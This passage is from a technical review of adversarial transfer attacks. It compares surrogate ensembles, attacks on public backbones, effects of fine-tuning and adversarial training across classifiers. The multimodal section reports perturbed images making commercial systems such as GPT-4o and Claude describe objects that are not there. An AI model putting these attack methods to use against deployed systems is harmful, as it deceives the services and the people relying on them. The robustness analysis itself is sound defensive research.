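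This result and the 0.4% success of an ordinary ResNet-50 against CLIP come from attacks that differ too much to establish that CLIP contains ImageNet features but not the reverse. One attack computes a separate perturbation for each picture, while the other optimises a single pattern over many pictures, which forces it to use features that work broadly. Springer and colleagues' adversarially trained surrogates show that ImageNet features can also steer CLIP when the surrogate makes them accessible.

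### Self-supervised surrogates trained on ImageNet

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in both its training data and its training objective. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* helps separate the effects of these differences because its attack, dSVA, uses surrogates trained only on ImageNet and without labels. The surrogates are DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and MAE, which learns to fill in hidden image patches. Both are ViT-B/16 models with about 86 million parameters.

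The attack trains a generator network to produce a perturbation for any image in one pass, with a budget of 10/255. Training pushes the surrogates' internal features for the perturbed image away from those for the original. The generator works best when it attacks the second-to-last layer, probably because the last layer is more specific to each model's training task. It also gives more weight to parts of the image where the surrogates' attention concentrates.

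*Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* reports an average fooling rate across 12 ordinary ImageNet classifiers of 65% with DINO as the surrogate, 66% with MAE and 79% with both. Rates on individual classifiers range from 97% on VGG-16 to 41% on MaxViT. The same method did worse on every target with a supervised ViT-B/16 as the surrogate. DINO and MAE were trained without class labels, so a difference in training objective doesn't by itself make a model's features too different for an attack to transfer.

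The advantage of self-supervised features over supervised ones is smaller than it appears in some of the comparisons. CDA, an older generator attack, averages 76% with a supervised ViT-B/16, four points below dSVA, and outperforms dSVA on two of the 12 targets.

The dSVA experiments do not test the effect of web-scale data, because the researchers chose DINO over DINOv2 to keep its training set comparable with those of the other surrogates. *Backbone is All You Need* used DINOv2 as a surrogate in its synthetic-image test. Attacks made on DINOv2 generalised to more vulnerable backbones, but attacks made on those backbones rarely fooled DINOv2. Low alignment alone would tend to limit transfer in both directions, so DINOv2 probably also has a wider margin than the other backbones in that task.

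## Attacks computed on many surrogates at once

Most of the success rates so far come from images made on a single surrogate. But an attacker can download hundreds of classifiers for free and use dozens of them together. If a target is robust mainly because its gradients differ from those of one ResNet-50, adding surrogates should weaken that protection.

An ensemble attack replaces the surrogate's loss with an average over T surrogates:

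L(x) = [ L_1(x) + L_2(x) + … + L_T(x) ] / T.

According to Wang and colleagues, the 2016 transfer study started this line of work by averaging the surrogates' predicted probabilities, and Dong and colleagues later averaged the surrogates' final scores or losses.

Averaging helps because the parts of a gradient that are peculiar to one surrogate mostly cancel, while the parts that several surrogates share add up. Suppose all the gradients have the same length, any two surrogates' gradients have cosine c, and each has cosine a with the target's gradient. The averaged gradient then has cosine

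a · √( T / (1 + (T − 1)·c) )

with the target's. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, measured a c of about 0.006 among three ImageNet surrogates. With that value, four surrogates double the alignment and 64 multiply it by 6.8. No number of surrogates could multiply it by more than 13. On the linear account, going from one surrogate to 64 is therefore like raising the perturbation budget almost sevenfold. The multiplier doesn't depend on a, so a poorly aligned target loses much of its protection but stays harder to fool than a well-aligned one.

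### A convergence theorem with little to say about 64 surrogates

*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024; not the Liu and Chen of the 2016 study) treats surrogates like training data. It considers targeted attacks, where a lower loss means that a classifier is closer to giving the chosen wrong label. Let x* be the image that minimises the expected loss over a distribution of classifiers, and x̂ the image that minimises the average loss over T surrogates. The theorem assumes that the surrogates are independent draws from that distribution and that x̂ approaches x* as T grows. The distance between the two images then shrinks like 1/√T, and the extra loss from using x̂ shrinks like 1/T.

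For the usual classification loss, Liu and colleagues put the extra loss at about D/(2T), where D is the number of pixel values and T is the number of surrogates. A 224-pixel colour image has D = 150,528, so 64 surrogates give an extra loss of about 1,200. The losses in their experiments lie between roughly 0 and 10, and the formula would need about 75,000 surrogates to give a value of 1. The theorem therefore gives no useful numerical prediction for any realistic ensemble. The proof also assumes that the gradient is zero at both images, which ignores the limit ε. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that public ImageNet models aren't independent draws, and they treat the theorem as a sign of convergence rather than an explanation of their measurements.

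Even if the attack converged perfectly, it would only produce the image x* that works best on the kind of classifier the surrogates came from. A billion-parameter model trained on web captions may be quite unlike a pool of ImageNet networks, in which case x* might not fool it.

### From one surrogate to 64

The experiments are more informative. Liu and colleagues collected 64 surrogates, ranging from AlexNet to ViT-L, and list 62 of them as trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The other two had ImageNet-21K pretraining. The seven targets came from families including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt, whose standard ImageNet versions have far fewer than a billion parameters. For 100 pictures and a budget of 8/255, the team tried to make each target answer "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" or "bird". They drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64 surrogates, and fitted

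attack success rate = α · log T + C.

Under this formula, each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points, which cannot continue past 100%. The fit's mean squared errors of 0.0023 to 0.0040 correspond to typical errors of five or six points. Because the fit uses only seven ensemble sizes, other curves that rise quickly and then flatten would probably fit about as well.

The team reports an improvement of more than 30% on ordinary classifiers. With "car" as the target label, their attack succeeded on 65% of images against Swin V2, 58% against ConvNeXt and 79% against ResNeXt-50, which are high rates for a targeted attack at this budget.

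When any wrong label counted as a success, the team had to lower the budget to 2/255, because the success rate easily reached 100% at larger budgets, leaving no trend to measure. In TA-Bench, the newer base-size models kept about 40% accuracy at 8/255 under a strong attack from a single ResNet-50, so a large ensemble apparently overcomes much of their resistance.

Liu and colleagues also report that, for a given label, α depends only on the target's architecture, while other differences between models affect only C. If this covers differences in size, attacks on a larger version of an architecture would start from a lower success rate but lose the same number of points with every doubling. Seven targets from a few families are weak evidence for such a rule.

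Plain averaging may not be the best way to use many surrogates. Liu and colleagues found that with momentum alone, the averaged gradient shrinks towards zero as surrogates are added, because their gradients point in nearly unrelated directions. They say this stalls the attack, and their main experiments instead used a method that favours directions the surrogates' gradients share. But momentum attacks keep only the sign of each gradient entry, so a short gradient can't stall them by itself. In the team's comparison, the momentum attack still improved with more surrogates, though less than the other attacks did.

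### What extra surrogates cost

An ensemble attack needs a gradient from every surrogate at every step, so 20 surrogates take about five times as much computation as four. Most earlier studies used fewer than five. Yang and colleagues avoid most of this cost with their selective ensemble attack, which draws a new random subset of the pool at each step. (X-Transfer saves computation in a similar way.) Over ten steps with four of 20 surrogates, the attack uses an average of

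20 · (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 18

different surrogates, but never more than four at a time.

All 20 surrogates were convolutional networks. The table gives success rates in percent for momentum attacks at 16/255, on 1,000 images that every model labelled correctly.

| Surrogates at each step | Inception-v4 | ResNet-v2-152 | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 89.7 | 91.2 | 54.7 | 52.0 |
| A random 4 of 20 | 97.7 | 97.4 | 77.3 | 78.6 |
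| All 20 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 85.5 | 87.4 |

Across eight attack methods and eight targets, including four defended targets, the average success rate was 82.4% with four fixed surrogates, 90.9% with four randomly selected ones and 95.2% with all 20. Random selection achieved about two-thirds of the full ensemble's improvement over the fixed four, using a fifth of the computation.

ViT-B and Swin-B, the largest of the ordinary targets at just under 90 million parameters each, respond differently to added surrogates. The attack's success rate rises most on these two in percentage points, because more of their images were left to fool. But going from four surrogates to 20 cuts the share of images that ViT-B still labels correctly only to about a third, from 45.3% to 14.5%, while for Inception-v4 it cuts the share to about a fifteenth. The reason is more likely architecture than size, since both models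 are transformers and all the surrogates are convolutional. A stronger attack, which also alters the images' frequency content at each step, closes most of the gap. With all 20 surrogates, it fooled ViT-B 95.0% of the time and Swin-B 93.7%.

Yang and colleagues also varied the size of the pool from four to 40, and found that gains slowed after about 20. Part of the slowdown comes from the design, because ten random draws of four from a pool of 40 use only about 26 different surrogates on average. Doubling the pool from 20 to 40 therefore added only about eight surrogates to the attack.

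### More surrogates, or more suitable ones?

A larger random ensemble is also more likely to include a model that resembles the target. About 11 of Liu and colleagues' 64 surrogates are transformers or close relatives. A single surrogate drawn at random is one of these 17% of the time, while a draw of four includes at least one 54% of the time and a draw of 16 about 97% of the time. Against a Swin target, some of the apparent effect of ensemble size could therefore come from including a transformer.

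A small experiment by Yang and colleagues separates the two. They started with three convolutional surrogates, ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11, and added a fourth model, but the attack still used three at each step. The figures are success rates in percent. CaiT and PiT are also transformers, and DPN-131 is a convolutional network.

| Added surrogate | MobileNet-v2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
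|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 94.7 | 58.8 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 66.9 | 73.8 |
| ViT-B | 97.1 | 95.9 | 84.4 | 77.9 |
| CaiT-S | 96.8 | 96.1 | 93.8 | 84.0 |

Against DeiT-B, adding another convolutional network as the fourth surrogate raises the success rate by five to eight points, while adding a transformer raises it by 26 to 35. One transformer can therefore help more than many additional convolutional networks. Variety among convolutional networks helps much less. Four surrogates from different convolutional families averaged 78.5% across eight targets, compared with 76.5% for four DenseNets.

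This makes other reports of gains from using more surrogates hard to interpret. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) found that every attack it compared improved as the ensemble grew from four to six to eight models, when tested on nine transformers and eight convolutional networks. But the step from four to six added a Swin and a BiT ResNet, so the mix of models changed along with the number. X-Transfer has the same problem, because its larger pools included larger CLIP encoders.

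The most relevant experiment would compute attacks jointly on dozens of ImageNet-1K classifiers and test them on named billion-parameter classifiers pretrained on web-scale data, but nobody appears to have published one. The closest results are for commercial systems and multimodal language models.

### Multimodal systems and CLIP surrogates

Liu and colleagues first sent adversarial images made on their ImageNet classifiers to three open multimodal models: LLaVA-1.5 and DeepSeek-VL, with about 7 billion parameters each, and Phi-3-vision, with about 4 billion. All three resisted attacks from small ensembles well. Attack success rose with the number of surrogates, but at very different rates for the three models. Phi-3-vision resisted best, even though it is the smallest. Encoder size doesn't explain the difference between it and LLaVA either, because both use a CLIP ViT-L/14 image encoder.

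The team then replaced the classifiers with 12 web-pretrained encoders, from ViT-B to the 1.8-billion-parameter ViT-bigG. The new attack moved a picture's embedding towards that of a picture of the chosen object. An attack counted as a success if the target system's description mentioned the object. The table gives success rates in percent for six of the nine systems. The averages cover all five objects.

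| Target | Average at 8/255 | Average at 16/255 | "Car" at 16/255 | "Cat" at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47 | 86 | 52 | 99 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 86 | 55 | 99 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 73 | 42 | 91 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 32 | 78 | 50 | 92 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 38 | 79 | 48 | 88 |
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 44 | 84 | 52 | 96 |

Liu and colleagues report a success rate of over 90% on GPT-4o, which holds for three of the five objects at 16/255. The average over all five is 86% at 16/255 and 47% at 8/255. A stricter measure, which rejects an image if the description also mentions noise or poor quality, gave rates about ten points lower at 8/255. Llama, with 90 billion parameters, did only about five points better against the attack than DeepSeek-VL, with 7 billion, and most of Llama's parameters are in the language model. The sizes of the commercial systems are undisclosed.

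These results don't show how much of the attack's success comes from using 12 surrogates, because the encoders also differ from the ImageNet classifiers in training data, objective and size, and the attack uses a different loss. Other studies suggest that the number of surrogates matters less than the attack method. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports over 90% success on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 with M-Attack, which uses only three CLIP encoders, the largest with about a billion parameters.

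Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, ran M-Attack and their own O-Attack on the same three encoders at 16/255. Across ten newer commercial systems, M-Attack averaged 36.2% and O-Attack 77.1%. O-Attack matches features from several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last, which makes it less dependent on one encoder's final output. On six of the systems, O-Attack averaged 81.4% with all three surrogates and between 60.0% and 74.9% with one or two removed. FOA-Attack, another recent method, reached 46.2% with all three. In these tests, removing surrogates weakened O-Attack, but the choice of method made a larger difference.

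The kind of surrogate matters here too. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tested a successor, M-Attack-V2, with different surrogate sets and all other settings fixed. Adding DINOv2-B and a small multimodal model to the CLIP encoders raised success on OpenAI's GPT-6 models by 7 to 14 points. In a follow-up run with 1,000 image pairs instead of 100, M-Attack-V2 reached 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% on GPT-6 Luna, while earlier attacks reached at most 36%. Transferred images can therefore still fool current systems, but the developers don't disclose enough about the image encoders to connect these rates with size or pretraining data.

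### Commercial image recognition services

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested services that return labels instead of descriptions. It computed each attack image on a single surrogate, mostly small ResNets, and covered 180 combinations of surrogate, training and attack method. The budget was very large, at ε = 0.1 (just over 25/255). The table gives the average percentage of images for which a service failed to return the right label, and the percentage for which it returned the surrogate's wrong label. The last column gives the failure rate for random noise, explained later in this section.

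| Service | Right label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present | Right label missing, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2 | 10.0 | 39.1 |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3 | 2.9 | 36.7 |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| Aliyun (Alibaba) | 6.4 | 9.7 | 25.4 |

The services had similar accuracy on clean photographs but very different failure rates under attack, and the more accurate services were not consistently more resistant. This is some evidence against using clean accuracy as a proxy for transfer resistance. The results provide little evidence about the effect of model size, because the services did not disclose their models. The researchers discourage comparing the services, because the test covered only ten kinds of object and the researchers had to match each service's labels to ImageNet's by hand.

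Pretraining the surrogates lowered the rate of missing right labels by about two points and raised the rate of matching wrong labels by about two. "Pretrained" here means trained on all of ImageNet rather than on about 4,000 pictures from ten classes, so the result isn't about web-scale data. The researchers suggest that causing any error depends on where the models' decision boundaries lie, while producing a particular wrong label depends on how well the surrogate has learned what that class looks like, which improves with better training. In a second task, classifying faces as male or female, pretraining the surrogate helped in both directions, so the pattern doesn't hold for every task.

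The random-noise test makes the untargeted results harder to interpret. The researchers randomly moved every pixel value up or down by the full budget, trying new patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had made 1,000 attempts. These patterns used no gradients, yet they caused more failures on every service than the average attack did. The comparison is slightly unfair because some of the attacks in that average deliberately kept their perturbations small. But at 25/255 a service can fail just because the picture is badly degraded, so a high untargeted success rate at this budget doesn't necessarily mean that the surrogate and the target have similar gradients.

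## Classifiers fine-tuned from publicly released backbones

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a billion-parameter network, so many download one and add their own classification layer. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 88.4% accuracy on ImageNet-1K from a linear layer on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter backbone (one whose weights don't change during training). *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) uses the same backbone to classify X-rays and trains only about 2.1 million parameters on top, so anyone can download the other 99.97% of the classifier. An attacker who knows the backbone has a far better surrogate than a ResNet-50, and Belousov and colleagues call shared frozen backbones a single point of failure.

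### Why the backbone is enough

Suppose the backbone turns a picture x into a list of features f(x), and a private linear layer W turns those features into one score per class. The attacker has f but not W, and may not even know the classes. The usual attack ignores the classes and lowers the cosine similarity between f(x + δ) and f(x), much like the label-free attacks on CLIP encoders. The private layer learned to recognise school buses from the features of school buses, so once the features stop resembling the original ones, the label usually changes too. (Similarity is at its maximum at the clean picture, where its gradient is zero, so these attacks usually start from a little random noise.)

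The target's gradient has much the same form as CLIP's, with W in place of the text embeddings:

g_t = Jᵀ Wᵀ (p − y),

Here p is the vector of predicted probabilities, y marks the correct label, and J again describes how the features respond to the pixels. The attacker's gradient is Jᵀv, where v is the direction in which the attack pushes the features. J is the same in both gradients because it depends only on the backbone.

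DINOv2-G has 1,536 features, so both gradients lie in the same 1,536-dimensional subspace of the 150,528-dimensional input space. Two random directions in that subspace typically have a cosine of about 0.026 in magnitude, ten times the figure for the whole space. An attacker can get much higher alignment than this by training a substitute for W on similar images, which brings v close to Wᵀ(p − y) and the alignment A close to 1. This applies to a backbone of any size, because the attacker's copy is the same size as the target's. A large target may still have a wide margin, but low alignment no longer protects it.

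*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (2023) designed universal perturbations to fool every classifier that inherits a given encoder. In *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) also chose which wrong label the classifier would give. They pushed each picture's features towards those of a target picture. Across nine dataset pairings, classifiers gave the target picture's label 61% to 100% of the time, with each rate averaged over ten encoders. The encoders were ResNet-18s pretrained on CIFAR-10, which is very far from foundation scale.

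### What each piece of knowledge adds

In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing how the target's developer tuned the backbone. They trained 352 classifiers from 21 public backbones. These were AlexNets, ResNets and two small transformers, none with more than about 60 million parameters. Twenty were pretrained on ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K, and the other, an AlexNet, was pretrained on YFCC100M, a set of about 100 million Flickr items.

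The classifiers covered four datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, and sets of pet and flower photographs). For each dataset, the team trained either the whole network (full fine-tuning) or only the new layers, and added either one new layer or three. They then compared four kinds of attacker over about 20,000 pairings:

| Attack | Knows the backbone's weights | Knows the tuning mode, dataset and number of new layers | Knows the target's final weights |
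|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | All | Yes |
| Proxy (a surrogate tuned from the same backbone) | Yes | Some or none | No |
| Backbone attack (features only) | Yes | None | No |
| Square Attack | No | None | No, but can query the target ten times per picture |

Proxy attacks weakened most when the attacker guessed the tuning mode wrong. A wrong guess about the dataset mattered less, and one about the number of new layers hardly mattered. Proxy attacks were nearly as effective as white-box attacks against targets with frozen backbones, but much less effective against fully fine-tuned targets, where knowing more about the tuning barely helped. The backbone attack beat almost all the proxy attacks, even though it used less information. The paper gives the sizes of these effects only in charts.

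Two of the paper's comparisons are weaker than they sound. It describes Square Attack as a strong black-box method but tests it with only ten queries per picture, though it says such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000. It also concludes that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker at least as much as knowing everything about the target except its weights. But it tests this with surrogates and targets tuned from the same SwAV ResNet-50, differing only in batch size, so the attacker who supposedly lacked the backbone's weights had a surrogate built from them.

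An appendix reports results for three AlexNets pretrained to colourise pictures from ImageNet-1K, the larger ImageNet and YFCC100M respectively. The average transfer rates against classifiers built on them differ by less than two points on every downstream dataset. This is only weak evidence that more pretraining data doesn't help, because the rates include errors on clean pictures and the paper doesn't give clean accuracies.

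*Backbone is All You Need* retested the backbone attack on its synthetic-image detectors. The table gives success rates in percent at ε = 8/255.

| What the attacker uses | CLIP | Swin | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone features only | 50 | 51 | 28 |
| Backbone and the attacker's own linear layer | 83 | 84 | 49 |
| Backbone and a layer trained with text descriptions of "real" and "fake" | 100 | 99 | 56 |
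| The detector itself (white-box) | 100 | 100 | 62 |

Disturbing the features in general works less well here, probably because the difference between real and generated photographs takes up a small part of the feature space. Training a substitute layer closes almost all of this performance gap. Against the CLIP detector, attacks using a substitute layer trained on just 100 real and 100 generated pictures succeeded 98.5% of the time. The rate fell to 85% with a different training dataset, and to 70% when the data augmentation was also unknown. Changing the number of layers in the detector's head made almost no difference, which agrees with Arakelyan and colleagues' ranking.

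### Downstream Transfer Attack and model size

The backbone attack disturbs only the final features, which full fine-tuning can change a lot. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, instead searched for the layers where a public Vision Transformer is easiest to disturb. Their attack measures the cosine similarity between each patch's clean and perturbed features and averages over the patches. It then works as follows:

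1. Add random noise and attack the first layer for three steps.
2. Stop if the average similarity has fallen below 0.25.
3. Otherwise start again and attack all the layers from a third of the way up to the top together.
4. Pick the four layers with the lowest similarity and attack only those, from a fresh start.

The search matters because the depth of the weak layers varies between models. They are near the bottom in MAE, in the middle in DINO and near the top in AugReg, a set of supervised transformers.

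The team tested ViT-Base models from these three pretraining methods on ten datasets, with ε = 10/255. After full fine-tuning, the models mislabelled 93.1% of the attacked images on average, including the roughly 14% they would have mislabelled anyway. The attack cut their accuracy from about 86% to about 7%, a relative drop of about 92%.

For the size comparison, the team fully fine-tuned AugReg models on four of the datasets. Two rival attacks are NRDM, which disturbs the features of one chosen layer, and PAP, which computes a universal perturbation. The figures are mean success rates in percent.

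| Target | Parameters | Downstream Transfer Attack | NRDM | PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 22 million | 93.07 | 74.41 | 16.78 |
| ViT-Base | 86 million | 88.25 | 91.15 | 20.66 |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | 75.25 | 58.23 | 4.75 |

Downstream Transfer Attack becomes less effective as model size increases, while the other two attacks do better on ViT-Base than on ViT-Small. The steady decline is doubtful, because in the paper's main results Downstream Transfer Attack averages 95.15% on the same ViT-Base model and the same four datasets, higher than on ViT-Small. PAP's ViT-Base figures also seem to be misplaced, since they match its main results for a DINO model. Its main results for the AugReg model average 35.28%. If the main results replace both attacks' ViT-Base figures, all three attacks do best on ViT-Base and worst on ViT-Large.

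So the evidence shows that ViT-Large is a hard target, but it doesn't establish a trend. The method's tuning could partly explain the difficulty, because four layers are a third of ViT-Base's 12 but only a sixth of ViT-Large's 24. Tuning is unlikely to be the full explanation, since the three attacks work differently and all do worst on ViT-Large.

More than half of the new attack's drop between ViT-Small and ViT-Large comes from one dataset, SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. The attack's success rate falls from 81% to 41% on SVHN, but only from 99% to 96% on food photographs. House numbers look little like ImageNet images, so fine-tuning probably has to change the backbone more. ViT-Large may have moved further from its public weights than ViT-Small did, which would lower alignment without widening the margin. Repeating the comparison with frozen backbones would help separate the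 effects of alignment and margin. All three models were pretrained on ImageNet-1K, according to the paper, so the comparison can't show the effect of web-scale data.

### Full fine-tuning, linear layers and adapters

Adapters fall between a frozen backbone and full fine-tuning. They keep the public weights unchanged and add small trainable parts. LoRA, the most common kind, adds low-rank matrices to the attention layers, and AdaptFormer adds small modules alongside the fully connected layers.

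Pulfer and colleagues used three public backbones to make adversarial images, then tested the images on classifiers that had been tuned on ImageNet in three ways. The backbones appear to be ViT-Base models. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy under attack on Imagenette, in percent.

| Backbone | Linear layer, frozen backbone | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
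| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

LoRA fine-tuning gives almost no protection, whereas full fine-tuning seems to stop most of the attack. The result for full fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with the 93% attack success rate that Zheng and colleagues report against fully fine-tuned models.

The perturbation budget probably explains much of the disagreement. Pulfer and colleagues limited overall distortion to a level that Belousov and colleagues equate to a budget of roughly 3/255, whereas Zheng and colleagues used 10/255. Pulfer and colleagues also attacked only the final features and fine-tuned on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, which can change the weights more than fine-tuning on a small dataset. If full fine-tuning reduces alignment without removing it, a larger budget or a better choice of layers can compensate.

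Zheng and colleagues also conclude that adapters leave models more exposed than full fine-tuning does. The average attack success rate they report rises from 93.1% with full fine-tuning to 95.2% with LoRA and 95.3% with AdaptFormer. Nearly all of that rise comes from DINO, where the rate goes from 88.1% to 94.3% and 95.9%. For the other two pretraining methods, the differences are about a point and don't consistently favour full fine-tuning. Success rates this high leave little room for a difference to show. Their comparison of internal features is better evidence, since adapters keep those features closer to the public model's than full fine-tuning does.

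### Backbones with a billion parameters

Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, tested all four sizes of DINOv2, up to the 1.14-billion-parameter DINOv2-G. An attack on the features alone, with a maximum change of 8/255 and the same limit on overall distortion, made DINOv2-G's features almost perpendicular to the clean ones (cosine similarity 0.12, compared with 0.05 to 0.09 for the smaller models). When the attack also used the linear classification layer, DINOv2-G's ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.2% to 0.3%, about the same as for the other sizes.

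The team then trained ten secret tokens to undo such attacks and added them to the backbone's input. For DINOv2-G, the tokens contain only about 15,000 numbers. Accuracy on adversarial images made with the public model rose from 0.3% to 63.1%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The smallest DINOv2 reached only 31.9%, so the larger models gained more from this defence. An attacker who obtained the tokens could include them when computing the gradient, so some of the protection may depend on secrecy.

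Private preprocessing is a less reliable safeguard. In Belousov and colleagues' tests on the smallest DINOv2 model, JPEG compression raised accuracy under PGD from zero to 52.7%, but the stronger SIA attack still reduced it to 2.8%.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger backbones are slightly harder to disturb. Pulfer and colleagues found that their feature attack worked better on smaller models, in line with DINOv2-G's small advantage in image retrieval. But *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested frozen DINOv2 backbones of up to 304 million parameters on spotting defects in manufactured objects, with a defence in place, and found that the smallest held up best. These differences are small compared with the effect of the attacker knowing the backbone.

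### Protection that depends on who holds the backbone

DINOv2 shows that web-scale pretraining can protect a classifier from attacks crafted on other models but leave it vulnerable to attackers who have its backbone. A synthetic-image detector built on DINOv2 resisted at least 90% of the adversarial images crafted on CLIP or Swin, but an attacker who combined the DINOv2 backbone with their own classification layer fooled it 56% of the time.

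Pretraining on data other than ImageNet can make a classifier's gradients less like those of ImageNet models, but classifiers fine-tuned from the same backbone have nearly the same gradients. Scale may make this similarity easier to exploit, because backbones that cost more to pretrain have fewer alternatives. An attacker can then more easily guess which backbone a service uses or attack several candidates together.

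If a classifier is fine-tuned from a publicly released backbone, an attacker can download that backbone and use it to make adversarial images. A low success rate for images made on a ResNet-50 is therefore weak evidence that the classifier is safe. A company that pretrains its own backbone and never releases it avoids this problem.

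## Adversarially trained classifiers up to a billion parameters

Developers trained almost all of the targets so far for accuracy, so any resistance to attacks was a by-product of size, data or architecture. Adversarial training aims at resistance directly, so it offers a way to compare the effect of the training objective with that of a larger model or more data.

### Training on the worst nearby picture

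Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower its average loss on clean pictures. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst picture within a budget ε of each original:

min over θ of Σ_i [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ; x_i + δ, y_i) ]

Finding the inner maximum means running a white-box attack on the current network. Developers can't find it exactly, so they run a few steps of PGD on each batch of images. They update the weights using the perturbed images and their original labels, then attack the updated network. The perturbations change as the network learns, so it can't simply memorise them.

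In the first-order account, adversarial training rewards small gradients and wide margins. It doesn't reward low alignment with other models, because it trains against white-box attacks, for which the alignment A is 1.

Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so training with a three-step attack takes about four times as much compute. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite 3 to 30 times the compute of ordinary training. (This Wang team is separate from the two behind the CLIP benchmark and the 2026 transfer benchmark.) The extra compute is the main reason most adversarially trained classifiers are small.

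### Defended targets in TA-Bench

TA-Bench includes three adversarially trained targets with roughly 90 million parameters each: a ConvNeXt-B, a Swin-B and a ViT-B with a few convolutional layers at its input. The table gives their mean accuracy (%) under attack at ε = 8/255, alongside that of the two groups of undefended targets.

| Surrogate | Attack | Nine main targets | 15 further targets | Three adversarially trained targets |
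|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 87.8 | 90.0 | 95.6 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Combined | 35.7 | 52.4 | 94.2 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | I-FGSM | 47.5 | 63.9 | 91.8 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Combined | 43.0 | 62.1 | 86.4 |

The combined attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 leaves the defended targets with 94.17% accuracy, far higher than either undefended group. The strongest attack from any ordinary surrogate, SGM on DeiT-B, only reduces accuracy to 92.05%. Using an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate reduces it to 86.37%.

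These percentages are higher than the models would achieve in practice, because Li and colleagues preselected images that their targets label correctly. On the full ImageNet validation set, the defended Swin-B labels only about 76% of clean images correctly. It is unclear whether the preselection covered the three defended models, but the weakest attack left them with 97.2% accuracy, so their clean accuracy on these images must be between about 97% and 100%. The combined attack from an ordinary ResNet-50 therefore lowered their accuracy by 3 to 6 points, and the one from the adversarially trained ResNet-50 lowered it by 11 to 14. The preselected images are also easier than average, so the models' margins on them are probably wider.

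The ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B come from the ARES-Bench team, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives a training budget of 4/255 for the Large versions of both. If the Base versions used the same budget, they withstood perturbations twice as large as those they had trained on.

### Same architecture, different objective

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. They ran 13 attacks that don't use the target's weights, of which nine are transfer attacks and four query the target. The perturbation budget was 4/255, and most of the transfer attacks used a normally trained WideResNet-50-2, a wider version of ResNet-50, as the surrogate.

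LGV, one of the strongest of these attacks, trains the surrogate a little further at a high learning rate and collects the slightly different networks this produces. It fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images and the adversarially trained one on 2.9%. Even at a perturbation limit of 16/255, none of the nine transfer attacks fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on more than 20% of images.

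No change in model size or training data in the earlier studies made nearly this much difference. In Mahmood and colleagues' tests, making a BiT ResNet forty times as large cut the success rate of momentum attacks from 55.3% to 24.4%.

The team then attacked nine defended models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by accuracy under AutoAttack. (The paper's abstract counts eight defences.) The next table gives attack success rates, in percent, at 4/255 for models of different sizes from the same two training recipes.

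| Target | Parameters | AutoAttack (white-box) | LGV (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12 million | 50.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 43.8 | 2.9 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 million | 42.9 | 2.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 million | 28.0 | 0.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 million | 26.0 | 1.1 |
| Swin-B | 88 million | 27.1 | 0.9 |
| Swin-L | 197 million | 26.0 | 1.0 |

Djilani and colleagues conclude that size has little effect on transfer among models trained with the same recipe. They may be right, but success rates near 1% are too low to test this well. The results for ConvNeXt-B and ConvNeXt-L differ by fewer than ten images out of 5,000. The newer recipe, which adds heavy augmentation and longer training, seems to matter more than size, though the architectures also changed.

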